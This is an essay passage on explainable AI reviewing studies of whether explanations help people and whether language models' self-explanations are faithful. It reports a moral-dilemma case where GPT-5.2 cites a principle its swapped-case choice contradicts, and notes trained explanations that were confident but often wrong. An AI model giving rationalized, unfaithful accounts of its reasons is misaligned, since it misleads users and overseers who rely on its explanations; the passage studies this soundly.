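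One reason for such differences is that an explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people information about the right answer that they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this idea to reanalyse two earlier studies. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations hardly helped because they gave people little new information. For example, most readers already know that "terrible" is a negative word. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

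This is close to what Watson and Floridi call relevance, and it supports the pragmatic view. An experienced loan officer may gain nothing from a LIME chart showing that high debt counts against an applicant.

People may also need practice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 articles that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The table compares people working with AI and explanations against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

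| Condition | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and correct answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations only | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

If people can check an explanation against what happened, they may learn which reasons to trust. Without explanations, being told the correct answers was not clearly linked to better results. But no study varied feedback within a single experiment, so the difference may have other causes. Explanations with feedback may also have no effect, given the uncertainty in the estimate. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect directly.

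If they are right, lending is a hard case. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. The applicant usually sees only one explanation, with no others to learn from.

### Explanations that language models write about themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in fluent sentences. These explanations don't use a surrogate, and they have no equivalent of K or a measured fit. Because they are easy to read, researchers mostly test whether a reader can use them to predict the model's other answers.

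Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two respects. They did this once with the explanation and once without. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

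$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, so the explanation has removed a third of their errors. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors. The gain was largest for questions about diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

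Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. It chose the option that killed the four men both times, so its choice can't have been based on that principle.

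This is the kind of case to expect if the rationalization objection is right. Another of the study's results also supports the objection, though less obviously. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations still removed 28% to 33% of errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. An outside model cannot report what went on inside the first one, yet its explanations were nearly as useful, so a good prediction is weak evidence that an explanation gives the real reasons. A plausible account from outside may still be good enough for people who want only functional understanding.

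The form of the explanation matters a great deal. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. Another language model then predicted the small models' answers to different questions about the same passages. Some explanations named the parts of the passage that had most influenced the answer. The researchers identified these parts much as LIME does, by altering the text and observing the output.

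| Explanation | Change in correct predictions, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A justification written together with the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

A single word and a single sentence would both count as one feature in LIME's formula, but only the sentence was useful. This weakens the idea that counting features measures interpretability, and it shows that the choice of terms matters a lot. Making the text more fluent did not make it more informative. One model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so much of the benefit probably came from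 information about the passage, such as the fact that it did not contain an answer.

All of these predictions came from language models, and people seem to gain much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the same two researchers asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When participants saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. On the same task, language models improved by about 30 percentage points if they were weak predictors and 15 if they were strong ones. They agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, so they are a poor substitute for people here.

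Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, but confidence rose a lot while accuracy barely rose, which looks more like the illusion that Chromik and colleagues described. The participants' notes show that people did well when an explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the next question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. This fits Woodward's requirement that an explanation include a generalization, and it supports the contrastive view more than any of the evidence on counterfactual formats does.

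Results are worse for strange behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected responses from ordinary use and ran experiments to find their causes. When one model described a short piece of code that picks a random number between 2 and 11, it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two quantities that were not a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

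For behaviour like this, the models' own explanations did not help other language models predict the effect of such changes. After models were trained to explain themselves, their new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. In related work, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reports a gain of 35 points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on more ordinary ones.

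Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the two studies used different tasks. Mayne and colleagues used tidy descriptions of people with a few features each, much like loan applications, while Karvonen and colleagues used open-ended requests and looked for mistakes and oddities. If Miller is right that people mostly ask why when something surprises them, the disappointing result from Karvonen and colleagues applies to many of the cases where people would want an explanation.

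Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none improved predictions either. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the request and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. A reader could learn that the model had registered the names "max" and "min" and had got the range wrong, without learning that different names would have prevented the mistake.
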